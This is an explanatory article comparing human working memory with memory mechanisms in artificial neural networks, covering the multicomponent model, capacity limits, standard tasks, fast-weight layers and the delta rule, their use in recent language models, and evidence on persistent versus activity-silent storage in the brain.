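# Working memory in artificial neural networks: comparisons with human working memory and with tensor models of cognition

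## What working memory is, and what a comparison with a network must show

Working memory is the ability to hold a little information for a few seconds and use it in a current task. People depend on it when they follow a long sentence, dial a number they have just heard, or do a sum without paper. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, must also hold information temporarily, because the right output usually depends on earlier input. Engineers have built several kinds of temporary store into these networks. Psychologists and computer scientists have compared these stores with human working memory, and some have used networks as models of it. Whether the comparison holds depends on how one defines working memory and what kind of similarity one is looking for.

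The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives mental calculation as a classic example of working memory. To add 79 and 86, people often start with the units. The 9 and 6 make 15, so the answer will end in 5 and there is a 1 to carry. In the tens, 7 and 8 make 15, and the carried 1 makes 16, so the answer is 165. While adding 7 and 8, the person has to remember the 5 and the carried 1, which that addition doesn't use. Remembering them is storage, and adding 7 and 8 is processing. Either can fail without the other, so someone who adds correctly but forgets the carried 1 will answer 155, and someone who forgets nothing but thinks that 9 and 6 make 14 will answer 164.

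Psychologists separate storage from processing by giving people a second task while they calculate, which occupies either their memory for words and sounds or their attention. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) review these experiments in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* and conclude that mental arithmetic depends mainly on those two resources, and that carrying and borrowing increase the demand on both.

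Short-term memory is the storage part of working memory on its own, and repeating a phone number straight back takes little else. Some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. The contents of short-term memory last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Long-term memory is the vast store of what a person has learned over a lifetime, such as the fact that 9 and 6 make 15. Episodic memory is the part of long-term memory that concerns particular past events. A person can recall such an event after it has left working memory, for example by remembering the next day that they got a sum wrong.

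The best-known evidence for separate short-term and long-term systems comes from patients. People with classic amnesia have damaged long-term memory, while a few other patients have poor short-term memory but preserved long-term memory. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, considers the two kinds of patient together a strong argument for separate systems. The psychologists Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer instead regard working memory as the currently active portion of long-term memory, with no separate stores for sounds or images.

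Disagreements like this one also appear in definitions of working memory. In *Mapping visual working memory models to a theoretical framework*, Ngiam lists thirteen definitions from a single book. Most describe what working memory does, but one includes only what active neural firing maintains, another equates working memory with a self-sustaining pattern of activity, and a third defines it as whatever the agreed tests measure. A comparison with machines has to start from function, because a definition that requires neural firing rules out artificial networks before anyone has examined them. An essay in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* series similarly advises psychologists to describe the phenomenon with as few assumptions from any one theory as possible.

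### Components and capacity

In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked what short-term memory is for. They knew of a patient who had a severely reduced span for spoken words but no obvious general difficulty in thinking, which was hard to explain if thinking depends on short-term memory. So they imitated the patient's condition in healthy adults by filling their short-term memory with irrelevant material while they reasoned, read prose or learned lists. As Hitch and colleagues recount, a full load impaired performance moderately, and a load well below the person's span impaired it little or not at all. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the store was only one part of a larger system. In their model a *central executive* directs attention, a *phonological loop* holds speech sounds, which fade quickly unless the person silently repeats them, and a *visuospatial sketchpad* holds images and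 locations. On this account, the patient had a damaged loop and an intact executive. In 2000 Baddeley added an *episodic buffer*, a small store that combines material from the other parts and from long-term memory. *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, 2026) renamed it the awareness buffer. The executive remains the weakest part of the model. Critics have long called it a little man in the head under another name, and Hitch and colleagues themselves rank its nature as the most important open issue.

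George Miller estimated in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) gathers evidence from many kinds of experiment and puts the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average. A chunk is a group of things strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS, for example, form four chunks for anyone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The limit of four appears only when people cannot form larger chunks or rehearse, for instance because the display holds too much to take in or because they must keep repeating an irrelevant word. Without these restrictions, adults manage about seven digits. Miller had suspected this all along. In an email quoted in *George Miller’s magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015), he attributed the seven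 to people combining a rehearsed opening segment with an echo of the list's end. Other researchers doubt that capacity should be measured in chunks, and some instead count the variables a person must relate at once (relational complexity).

### The standard tasks

The delayed-response task is the simplest of the tests that matter here. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, describes the usual form. A monkey watches an experimenter put a reward in one of two wells and cover both with identical plates. A screen comes down for 5 to 10 seconds, and when it goes up the monkey has to choose a well. Nothing in view indicates the right one, and the side varies unpredictably between trials, so the monkey has to remember "left" or "right" during the delay. The task tests very little besides this retention. Monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region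 towards the front of the brain, cannot do it properly.

Span tasks measure how much a person can hold in working memory. In digit span, the experimenter reads out increasingly long lists of digits until the person can no longer repeat them in order. Complex span tasks, such as reading span, add processing to recall. In reading span, people read a series of unrelated sentences and then recall the last word of each, typically managing three or four. Allen and colleagues note that complex span scores correlate highly with measures of general intelligence.

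In the N-back task a person sees or hears a long series of items and reports, for each, whether it matches the one N places earlier. With N set to 2 and the letters K, T, K, the correct response to the second K is yes. With K, T, R, K it is no, because the match lies three places back. The second K is then a *lure*, and a person who says yes to any letter that feels familiar will get it wrong. *Exploring the n-back task* lists familiarity among the things that may drive people's answers instead of active recall. Cowan left the task out of his capacity estimates because the person has to keep revising the set of the last N items, and the revising may itself use up storage. That would explain why the task is still hard at N = 3.

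Span and N-back tasks may not measure the same thing. A meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.20 between complex span and N-back scores. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, objected that scores on any single test also reflect measurement error and features specific to that task, so two unlike tests can correlate weakly and still draw on a common ability. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* reports that the correlation rose to 0.69 when Schmiedek's group used three tasks of each kind and estimated the ability behind each set. This correlation is strong, but well below what identical abilities would produce. The same problem arises when a network is tested on one of these tasks, and there is more reason to take it seriously because abilities that go together in people need not go together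 in a machine.

### Networks in outline

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that changes with every input, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A unit adds up what it receives through its connections and turns the total into its own activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, after which they normally stay fixed, so they resemble long-term memory more than working memory. They are called *slow weights* here.

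Recent information has to be stored elsewhere. A *recurrent network* takes its input one item at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next, so a trace of earlier items can persist as a pattern of activation. Most language models use *attention* instead. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each earlier piece of text. At each new piece, it scores all the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the stored vectors in those proportions. The *context window* is the stretch of earlier text that the model can use in this way, and it can be as long as a book. This kind of attention shares its name with human attention, but its definition doesn't limit it to a handful of items.

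A recurrent network that adds 79 and 86 digit by digit could keep the carried 1 as the activation of a single unit. A language model could instead write the 1 in its answer and attend to it later, which looks more like a person adding on paper than one adding in their head.

### Three claims in one word

Calling a network's store analogous to working memory can mean three very different things, which people easily confuse. The first is that the network behaves as people do. The second is that it performs the same computation, keeping the same information in a comparable form and carrying out the same steps on it. The third is that the physical mechanism is the same, so that whatever changes in the brain when a person remembers something has a counterpart in the network.

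A program that stores the first seven digits of any list and discards the rest has a digit span of seven, like an ordinary adult. It matches the adult's behaviour on this one test, but its computation and mechanism are different. If Cowan is right, the adult reaches seven by grouping and rehearsing digits to get past a limit of about four, and the program does neither. The memory cells in the chip that runs it also don't resemble neurons.

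Even the match in behaviour is limited. If the program also accepted letters and was given FBICBSIBMIRS, it would still stop at seven, while a person who spots the acronyms may recall all twelve. A claim that a network behaves like human working memory therefore needs tests under many conditions, and it needs to compare errors as well as scores. Psychologists have an agreed list of benchmark findings for human working memory, graded by how well established each one is, and *A cognitive nose?* uses it to decide whether memory for smells counts as working memory. One could test a network against the same list, though it rests entirely on verbal and visuospatial experiments. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) gives an example of the detail required. It reports that as word lists grew longer, people increasingly confused the right word with others from the same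 list, but very rarely chose a word from outside it. A network that made errors as often as people do, but often chose words from outside the list, would not match this finding.

Some networks do well by that standard. Hitch and a colleague built one to simulate the phonological loop, and it reproduced the effects of similar-sounding words, long words and blocked rehearsal, as well as the mistakes people make in recalling order. But Hitch and colleagues concede that all such models lack executive control, so the network could not use its store to reason or do arithmetic.

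Different computations can produce the same answers, so even a close match in behaviour does not show that a network and a person use the same computation. Research on visual working memory faces the same problem. Some researchers hold that people have a few discrete slots and guess at random about any item not held in a slot. Others hold that people spread a limited resource over all the items and remember some of them very badly. Random guesses and very bad memories produce similar responses, and in simulations that Ngiam cites, it took a million noise-free responses to tell them apart. A claim about computation therefore needs evidence from inside the system. Researchers can get this evidence from a network by reading and altering its activations. If a unit holds the carried 1, for example, setting that unit to zero should change the answer from 165 to 155 without affecting sums that involve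 no carrying. The equivalent methods in humans are cruder. Researchers can give people a second task that occupies one component of working memory, or study a patient who has lost one.

Evidence for the physical mechanism has to come from the brain. Prefrontal damage ruins a monkey's performance on the delayed-response task, which shows that the monkey needs that region, but not whether the memory was held by neurons that kept firing or by synapses (the junctions between neurons) that had changed for a few seconds. Recordings during the delay are needed to distinguish the two. A network must then store information by the mechanism found in the recordings, with activations corresponding to firing and weights to synapses. A network that met this requirement could still behave nothing like a person. If its connections changed with each input, much as synapses can, it might hold hundreds of items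 at once and never show a limit of four.

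## Fast weights: memory held in changing connections

A recurrent network keeps recent information in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Brains have no such strict division, because synapses change constantly and some of the changes last only seconds. Artificial networks can do something similar with *fast weights*, which are connection strengths that change with each input while the network runs, so the connections hold a record of recent input. Such a network could store the carried 1 in a sum as a temporary change in its connections, without having to keep any unit active to represent it.

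### Origins

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published one of the first mathematical models of neural networks. They considered "alterable synapses" as a way for a network to remember, and argued that loops of fixed connections could also provide memory. Recurrent networks later used such loops. *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) presents fast weights as the result of modelling alterable synapses directly.

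Christoph von der Malsburg revived the idea in 1981. He proposed that the effective strength of a connection is the product of a slow part, which doesn't depend on the current context, and a fast part, which does. He meant this to represent which things belong together at a given moment. If one unit stands for "red" and another for "square", a temporary link between them could mean that the square is the red object. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added the two parts instead of multiplying them, and trained both by the same procedure at different speeds. The networks in these two designs did not learn to control their own fast weights.

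Jürgen Schmidhuber took that step in 1991 and 1992, according to the history in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025). His design has two networks. A *slow network*, with ordinary weights, reads each input and computes changes to the weights of a *fast network*, which produces the output. Training adjusts the slow network to reduce errors in that output, so it learns which changes to make. After training, only the fast weights change. Researchers now call such a system a *fast weight programmer*.

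One of Schmidhuber's motives was storage space. A recurrent layer with 100 units has 100 activations in which to keep recent information, whereas a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 connections. A slow network that specified the changes to these connections one by one would need a separate output for each. In the version that later researchers took up, the slow network instead produces two vectors of 100 numbers each. Multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other gives all 10,000 changes, in a table called the *outer product* of the two vectors.

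Most of this history comes from Schmidhuber and his collaborators. Ba, Hinton and colleagues tell it a little differently in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016). They credit Hinton and Plaut with suggesting that fast weights could let a network work on a subproblem and then return to the main one, and Schmidhuber with pointing out in 1993 that the whole system could be trained. They add that neither paper implemented this use.

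Ba and colleagues added fast weights to a recurrent network. At each step, the network stores its current pattern of activation in the fast weights, where older patterns gradually fade. Then, during a brief settling process, the fast weights pull its activation towards earlier patterns that resemble the current one. They tested networks on strings such as c9k8j3f1, followed by one of the letters. If the letter was c, the right answer was 9. With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights got 1.8% of the test strings wrong, while an LSTM, a widely used kind of recurrent network, got 60.8% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the LSTM could do the task but needed more units.

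Another of their experiments comes closer to working memory in the full sense, because the network had to store one thing while processing another. It received each handwritten digit as a series of 24 small patches, some coarse and some detailed, and the fast weights held unfinished results from the coarse level while the network processed the detailed patches. With 50 features, it misclassified 7.2% of the digits, against 12% for an LSTM. With 200 features, the gap was much smaller, at 0.85% against 1.10%.

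### The timescale argument

Ba and colleagues also defended fast weights as a realistic model of the brain, on grounds of timing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Working memory, attention and priming (the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one) operate over periods from about 100 milliseconds to minutes.
2. Neural activation lasts only about 10 milliseconds, unless the circuit has "dynamical attractor states", which are patterns of activity that keep themselves going.
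3. Long-term changes in synapses take minutes to hours to develop.
4. Synapses also undergo short-term changes on the timescale in between. After a neuron fires, leftover calcium can strengthen its synapses for a while, and a depleted supply of neurotransmitter can weaken them.

They infer that the brain "also—or perhaps primarily" keeps temporary information in short-term synaptic changes, and that research on artificial networks may have focused too much on activations.

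The exception for self-sustaining activity matters a great deal. A neuron in a loop gets back some of the excitation it sends out. If its activity alone would fade with a time constant of 10 milliseconds (falling to about 37% of its initial level in that time), and the loop returns a fraction w of the activity, the time constant becomes 10/(1 − w) milliseconds. With w = 0.9 it is 100 milliseconds, and with w = 0.998 it is 5 seconds, as long as the shorter delays in the monkeys' delayed-response task.

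Such a loop needs precise tuning, since w = 1.002 would make the activity grow instead of fade. But real neurons respond little to weak input and have a maximum firing rate. A loop of units with these two properties can have two stable states, one quiet and one active. A brief input switches the loop on, and it stays on until something switches it off. One such loop for "left" and another for "right" could store the position of the reward throughout the delay.

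The argument therefore rules out only activity in circuits without enough feedback, and the cortex has many feedback connections. Short-term synaptic change could still plausibly store memories, and Irie and Gershman suggest which receptors might implement it, but timing alone is no reason to prefer it to sustained firing.

Ba and colleagues add that short-term changes are specific to each synapse, so a network of 1,000 neurons could store information in up to a million places instead of 1,000. This is a good engineering reason to want fast weights, but it is weak evidence that people use them, because adults hold only about four chunks in working memory and 1,000 activations seem to be plenty for that.

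### Storing and retrieving a pair

Most fast-weight layers today use a simple form of Schmidhuber's design. The slow network multiplies each input by three fixed matrices to produce three vectors. These are a key k, under which to file something, a value v, which is the thing to file, and a query q, for looking something up. The fast network is a single matrix W, which starts at zero. At step t the layer writes and then reads:

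W_t = W_(t-1) + v_t ⊗ k_t

y_t = W_t q_t

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, here a matrix with a row for each entry of the value and a column for each entry of the key. To read, for each row of W, the layer multiplies the row's entries by the matching entries of the query and adds up the results. Irie and Gershman note that the tensor product representation, an older method of binding two pieces of information, is also based on the outer product.

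Suppose a network is adding 79 and 86 and has to remember that the units digit of the answer is 5 and the carry is 1. Let the key for "units digit" be (1, 0) and the key for "carry" be (0, 1). Let the arbitrary codes (3, 1) and (0, 2) stand for the digits 5 and 1. The outer product for the units digit has rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and the one for the carry has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). Adding them gives a matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2).

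To look up the carry, the network uses the query (0, 1). The first row gives 3×0 + 0×1 = 0 and the second gives 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, so the result is (0, 2), the code for 1. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), the code for 5.

This works perfectly because the two keys are *orthogonal*, meaning that their *dot product*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Suppose the key for "carry" is instead (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 but whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0.6. The matrix now has the rows (3, 0) and (2.2, 1.6). Looking up the units digit gives (3, 2.2), which is the right value, (3, 1), plus 0.6 times the value of the carry. Looking up the carry gives (1.8, 2.6) instead of (0, 2). This error is called interference. For any number of pairs, if all keys have length 1, looking up one key returns its own value plus every other value multiplied by the dot product of that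 value's key and the key being looked up.

Since the errors consist of other stored values, a network that picks the nearest match will tend to mix up the items on a list. People do this too, as in the word lists Oberauer describes. But this is only weak evidence that people use fast weights, because a memory that stores items separately and sometimes retrieves the wrong one would make the same mistakes.

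### Correcting what is already there

In 79 + 86, the tens column also produces a carry of 1, so the network stores the same pair twice. With the original, orthogonal keys, the second write changes the bottom row of W from (1, 2) to (1, 4). Looking up the carry now gives (0, 4), which doesn't stand for anything. Replacing a value also fails. If the tens column had produced no carry, and (1, 1) were the code for 0, the network would add (1, 1) to the old value and get (1, 3).

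The *delta rule* avoids both errors by checking what the memory already contains:

W_t = W_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − W_(t-1) k_t) ⊗ k_t

The term W_(t-1) k_t is the value that the memory currently returns for the key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference. The slow network computes the writing strength, β, for each input, usually as a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1, storing "the carry is 1" a second time changes nothing, because the difference is zero. To change the carry to 0, the layer writes (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1). Adding this to the old value gives (1, 1).

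Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a training method that adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the squared error between output and target. A fast-weight layer applies the rule at every input, even after training has ended, with the key as the rule's input and the value as its target.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, tested the rule on sequences of 40 pairs with only 20 different keys, so that many keys received a new value. When given a key, the network had to return its latest value. The delta rule did better than the alternatives, and the additive rule failed. The researchers also trained small language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. In the larger of two model sizes, the delta rule reduced perplexity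 from 33.0 to 31.5, while an ordinary transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) reached 29.6. When the models carried their memory over from one segment of text to the next, perplexity rose above 260 with the additive rule but was 29.4 with the delta rule.

The delta rule still allows interference between different keys. If the network stores the units digit under (1, 0) and then the carry under (0.6, 0.8), it retrieves the carry exactly, but retrieves the units digit as (1.92, 1.84) instead of (3, 1). The additive rule damaged both readings, while the delta rule damages only the earlier one. Writing both pairs a few more times in turn would bring both readings close to their correct values.

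A stronger version of the rule, in which β can go up to 2, lets a network keep certain running tallies. For example, the memory could be a single number that starts at 1, and the network could write the value 0 with β = 2 for every 1 in the input. Each write changes the number to the old one plus 2 × (0 − the old one), which reverses its sign. A negative number at the end means the input contained an odd number of 1s. Irie and Gershman report that layers of this type can solve such tasks, but layers that only add new pairs and let old ones fade cannot.

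### Decay

A simpler way to make room is to let everything in the memory fade, by multiplying the old matrix by a number λ slightly below 1 before each write:

W_t = λ W_(t-1) + v_t ⊗ k_t

Ba and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in most of their experiments. At that rate a stored pattern loses half its strength in 13 or 14 steps and about 95% of it in 60. The pattern weakens only when the network receives an input, however much time passes between inputs. Although this decay resembles the fading of unrehearsed items in human short-term memory, it is therefore closer to forgetting caused by new material than by the passage of time.

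Designs differ mainly in how they set the rate of decay. A layer called RetNet uses a constant rate. Mamba2 computes a new rate for each input, so it can keep its memory through a long passage and clear it when the subject changes. Gated Linear Attention uses different rates for different parts of the matrix. Decay doesn't always help, and Irie and Gershman mention unpublished experiments in which it made networks worse at certain games.

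### How many pairs fit

Two vectors of two numbers can be at right angles to each other, but a third cannot be at right angles to both. If a network already uses the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the key for a third pair must overlap with at least one of them. In general, keys with d entries allow at most d pairs to be stored without interference. More pairs can be added to the matrix, but some readings will then contain traces of other values.

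Schlag and colleagues tested this limit with keys of 64 entries and lists of 20 to 600 pairs. A standard fast-weight layer with the additive rule began to make errors at about 60 pairs. They then expanded each key to a longer vector before storing it. The simplest version turns two numbers into four, only one of which is nonzero, and the signs of the original two determine which one. The keys (1, 1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and any two keys whose signs differ become orthogonal. With expanded keys of 128, 256 and 384 entries, errors appeared as the number of pairs approached the number of entries in the key.

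So the memory has a capacity limit, but an engineer sets it by choosing the length of the keys, and the rule gives no reason to expect a limit of about four. A limit of 64 pairs applies to only one matrix. A language model has many layers, usually with several such matrices in each, so we can't infer from the length of its keys how many items the whole model can remember.

### Attention without softmax

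An attention layer produces keys, values and queries in the same way as a fast-weight layer, but it keeps every key and value in a growing list. Its relevance scores are the dot products of the query with each key, and a function called *softmax* turns them into proportions. Without softmax, the output is just the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its score:

y_t = v_1 (k_1 · q_t) + v_2 (k_2 · q_t) + … + v_t (k_t · q_t)

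Multiplying the outer product v_1 ⊗ k_1 by the query gives v_1 (k_1 · q_t), which is the first term of this sum. The same is true of every other term, so the query can move outside the brackets:

y_t = (v_1 ⊗ k_1 + v_2 ⊗ k_2 + … + v_t ⊗ k_t) q_t = W_t q_t

The sum in brackets is the matrix that a fast-weight layer with the additive rule builds up step by step, so the growing list and the fixed-size matrix always give the same output. The *linear transformer*, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this equivalence. It replaces softmax with a simpler function that permits the rearrangement, so the computation needed to process a text grows in proportion to its length, rather than with the square of its length as in ordinary attention.

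Softmax makes retrieval more selective. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In the example with overlapping keys, a query for the units digit gives a score of 1 to the right key and 0.6 to the key for the carry. If training makes the queries ten times as long, the scores become 10 and 6. Softmax turns these into weights of 98.2% and 1.8%, and the blended value is about (2.95, 1.02), close to the correct (3, 1). Without softmax, the longer query multiplies the whole output by ten, so the carry's share of it stays the same.

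The same exponential prevents the rearrangement, so ordinary attention has to keep its list. Researchers have approximated softmax with fast-weight matrices, but the match becomes exact only if the keys have infinitely many dimensions. Irie and Gershman point out, however, that an endlessly growing list is no more powerful than a fixed-size matrix if the network cannot read it selectively. The equivalence holds only for attention without softmax, so it does not imply that every language model has fast weights.

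The equivalence also shows that a network's output can reveal little about how it stores memories. Ba and colleagues presented fast weights as a way to avoid keeping copies of past activity. In their simulations, though, it was more efficient to keep a list of past activation patterns and compare the current one with each of them, which is mathematically guaranteed to give the same result.

### Fast weights in current language models

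Several of the largest openly available language models of 2026 contain fast-weight layers. Many of them use Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced, or one of its successors. It combines the delta rule with decay:

W_t = α_t W_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − α_t W_(t-1) k_t) ⊗ k_t

The slow network computes α and β for each input. When α is close to 0, the layer clears its whole memory, and when α is close to 1, it corrects one entry and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

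These models are usually hybrids that combine fast-weight layers with attention layers, because attention is better at retrieving exact details. Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the ratio as three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer. Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, also uses Gated DeltaNet, according to Deutscher's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a successor to Gated DeltaNet, in 69 of its 93 layers, and that the November update, K3.1 Pro, changed only the other 24. Other hybrids, such as Granite and Nemotron, use Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

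Developers mostly choose these layers to save memory, since the matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes. The layers may have other advantages. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* outperformed Olmo 3, an earlier and largely comparable model, on standard evaluations. It uses Gated DeltaNet in place of Olmo 3's attention layers that see only a limited stretch of recent text. None of this is evidence about the brain, because developers chose the layers for efficiency and performance.

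Newer versions of the rule give a network finer control over what it forgets. In Gated DeltaNet, a single α weakens everything in the matrix, including pairs that the network still needs. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) discusses this drawback. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay rate for each entry of the key. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), it could let the carry fade and keep the units digit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares the two rules in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and reports that Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

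Both rules use one number, β, to set how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) sets the two amounts separately but still erases and writes under the same key. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) lets the network erase under one key and write under another. The N-back task seems to need something like this, because each new letter makes an older one unnecessary, and the network may have stored the two under different keys.

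## Where the brain holds working memory: sustained firing or changed synapses

The brain could keep a memory for a few seconds by sustained firing, which neuroscientists call persistent activity, or in changed synapses, a form of activity-silent storage that resembles fast weights. Timing alone can't settle which it uses, but the two should look different in recordings. A memory held by firing should be readable at every moment of the delay with enough electrodes, whereas one held in synapses could survive even if the firing stopped.

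### Firing during the delay

In 1971 Joaquín Fuster and Garrett Alexander reported that neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex fired faster during the delay of a delayed-response task, when nothing in view could be driving them. Later experimenters mostly used places on a screen instead of two wells. The monkey stares at a central spot while a cue flashes at one of several places around it, and after a delay it must look where the cue was. Many prefrontal neurons fire through the delay mainly for one of these places, so their firing indicates the remembered location. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recount in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* that researchers have since found such firing in many brain areas and several species, and that it became the dominant explanation of working memory.

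Delay firing is also related to mistakes. According to the review of earlier work in Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, monkeys are more likely to choose wrongly on trials with weak delay firing, and small deviations in where they look are associated with differences in firing among these neurons. Inattention could explain the first finding, since a monkey that barely noticed the cue would have weak delay firing and also forget the location, but it explains the second less well. Neither finding shows where the memory is stored. If synapses held the location and kept triggering the firing, a weak synaptic trace would cause both weak firing and errors.

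Stimulating the brain gives more direct evidence of cause. In *Neural correlates of memory updating in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys saw a series of cues on the left or right and had to look towards either the latest cue or the one before it, much as in an N-back task. In one session that the paper describes in detail, an electrical current early in the delay caused more errors when the monkey needed the earlier cue and that cue had appeared on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. The current had no such effect when the monkey needed the latest cue, so it seems to have damaged one particular memory rather than confusing the animal in general. We can't tell from this result what the memory consisted of, because a current strong enough to disturb firing can also disturb synapses.

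Persistent firing is also less common than textbooks suggest. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that only a minority of prefrontal neurons keep up memory-specific firing through a delay. Firing also rises towards the end of a delay of predictable length, and it disappears if the monkey has to do an attention task at the same time. Their own analysis of four monkeys found that different neurons carried the location at different moments, and that some neurons changed which location they responded to most strongly. When one neuron falls silent, another that nobody is recording may therefore be carrying the location instead.

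### Probing a silent memory

*'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* (2015) looked for another store of working memory because neural activity during the delay waxes and wanes. On this view, a cue triggers a burst of firing that temporarily strengthens some synapses, which can then hold the memory while the neurons are quiet. Simulations with plastic synapses show that this can work in principle. Such a memory is hard to detect because ordinary recordings pick up neural activity, not synaptic strength.

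One way around this is to send the brain the same input each time and see whether the response depends on what the person is remembering. The fast-weight matrix for the sum 79 + 86 shows why this should work. With a carry of 1, the matrix had the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the query (1, 1) returns (3, 3). With a carry of 0, coded as (1, 1), the rows would be (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the same query would return (4, 2). The response therefore reveals the carry even if no unit was active before the query arrived.

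Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, tested this in people, using a bright, meaningless image as the query. They called it "pinging" the brain, by analogy with sonar. Thirty volunteers saw two striped patterns, each tilted at some angle. A cue then told them which one to remember, and about a second later the bright image appeared for a tenth of a second. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) recorded the response. Trials with similar angles produced similar responses across the electrodes from about 150 to 400 milliseconds after the image appeared, but only for the pattern that people still needed to remember.

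In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which one would be tested first. The pattern they needed later soon could no longer be decoded from the EEG. The flash made both patterns decodable, though the evidence for the later one was weaker (p = 0.045 for the response as a whole). After the first test, only the pattern still to be tested could be decoded from the response to a second flash. The brain's response to the flash didn't resemble its response to the patterns themselves, so the flash did not simply replay the original perception. In a third experiment, with 20 people, the flash didn't affect accuracy.

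Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used a magnetic pulse through the skull instead of a flash. Volunteers remembered two items, each from a different one of three categories (faces, words and directions of motion), and the unused category provided a baseline. A cue then indicated which item would be tested first. Signs of the other item in brain scans dropped to the baseline level, but returned if a second cue indicated that item.

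They then repeated the task with EEG and gave a single pulse two to three seconds after the first cue. The unattended item briefly became decodable again. When they gave the pulse after the second cue, when the person no longer needed the uncued item, that item did not become decodable. The longer delay might explain this, but Fulvio and Postle (2020) argue against that explanation in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*.

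Rose and colleagues noted that their decoder recognised categories, so the pulse might have revived "something with a face" and not the particular face. They therefore used the unattended item as a lure in the first test, and people wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse. This is some evidence that the pulse revived the particular face, but the test included no new items from the unattended category, so the errors could also have come from the pulse making any face seem familiar. *A TMS-EEG Exploration of Latent Working Memory*, a University of Notre Dame thesis, provides stronger evidence. In that study, the pulse made the unattended item's angle decodable again, and people remembered the item better when the pulse targeted it.

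If these memories are stored in synapses, the brain must also have a way of removing them selectively. In the first experiment by Wolff and colleagues, one pattern vanished about a second after the cue while the other stayed. Uniform decay can't do this in a fast-weight matrix, but the delta rule could, by writing an empty value under the unwanted pattern's key. Models of silent storage in the brain have no obvious equivalent, because any firing in these models changes the synapses, whether or not the person still needs the item.

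### A weak signal instead of silence

The sonar analogy depends on the memory producing no firing before the flash. If a few neurons were still firing weakly for the unattended pattern, the flash would act on activity that differed from one remembered pattern to another. The response could then differ even if no synapse had changed.

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the data from Wolff and colleagues and found signs of such activity. The original analysis had used raw voltages. When Barbosa and colleagues instead used the strength of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles a second, they could decode the unattended pattern throughout the delay, but still not the discarded one. In the raw voltages pooled across all sessions, the evidence for the unattended pattern fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06),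 but it was clear in the sessions with good recordings early in the delay (p = 0.002). Wolff and colleagues had therefore probably missed a weak signal.

They propose that the flash makes this faint signal easier to read by reducing noise. The EEG varied less from trial to trial after a flash, as it does after most visual stimuli. They had also reported that the flash revealed the unattended memory only in sessions where they could already decode it. But they withdrew the graph behind that claim in *Correction* (Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte, 2022), because the way they had set the baseline made it uninterpretable. The finding of continuing activity still stands.

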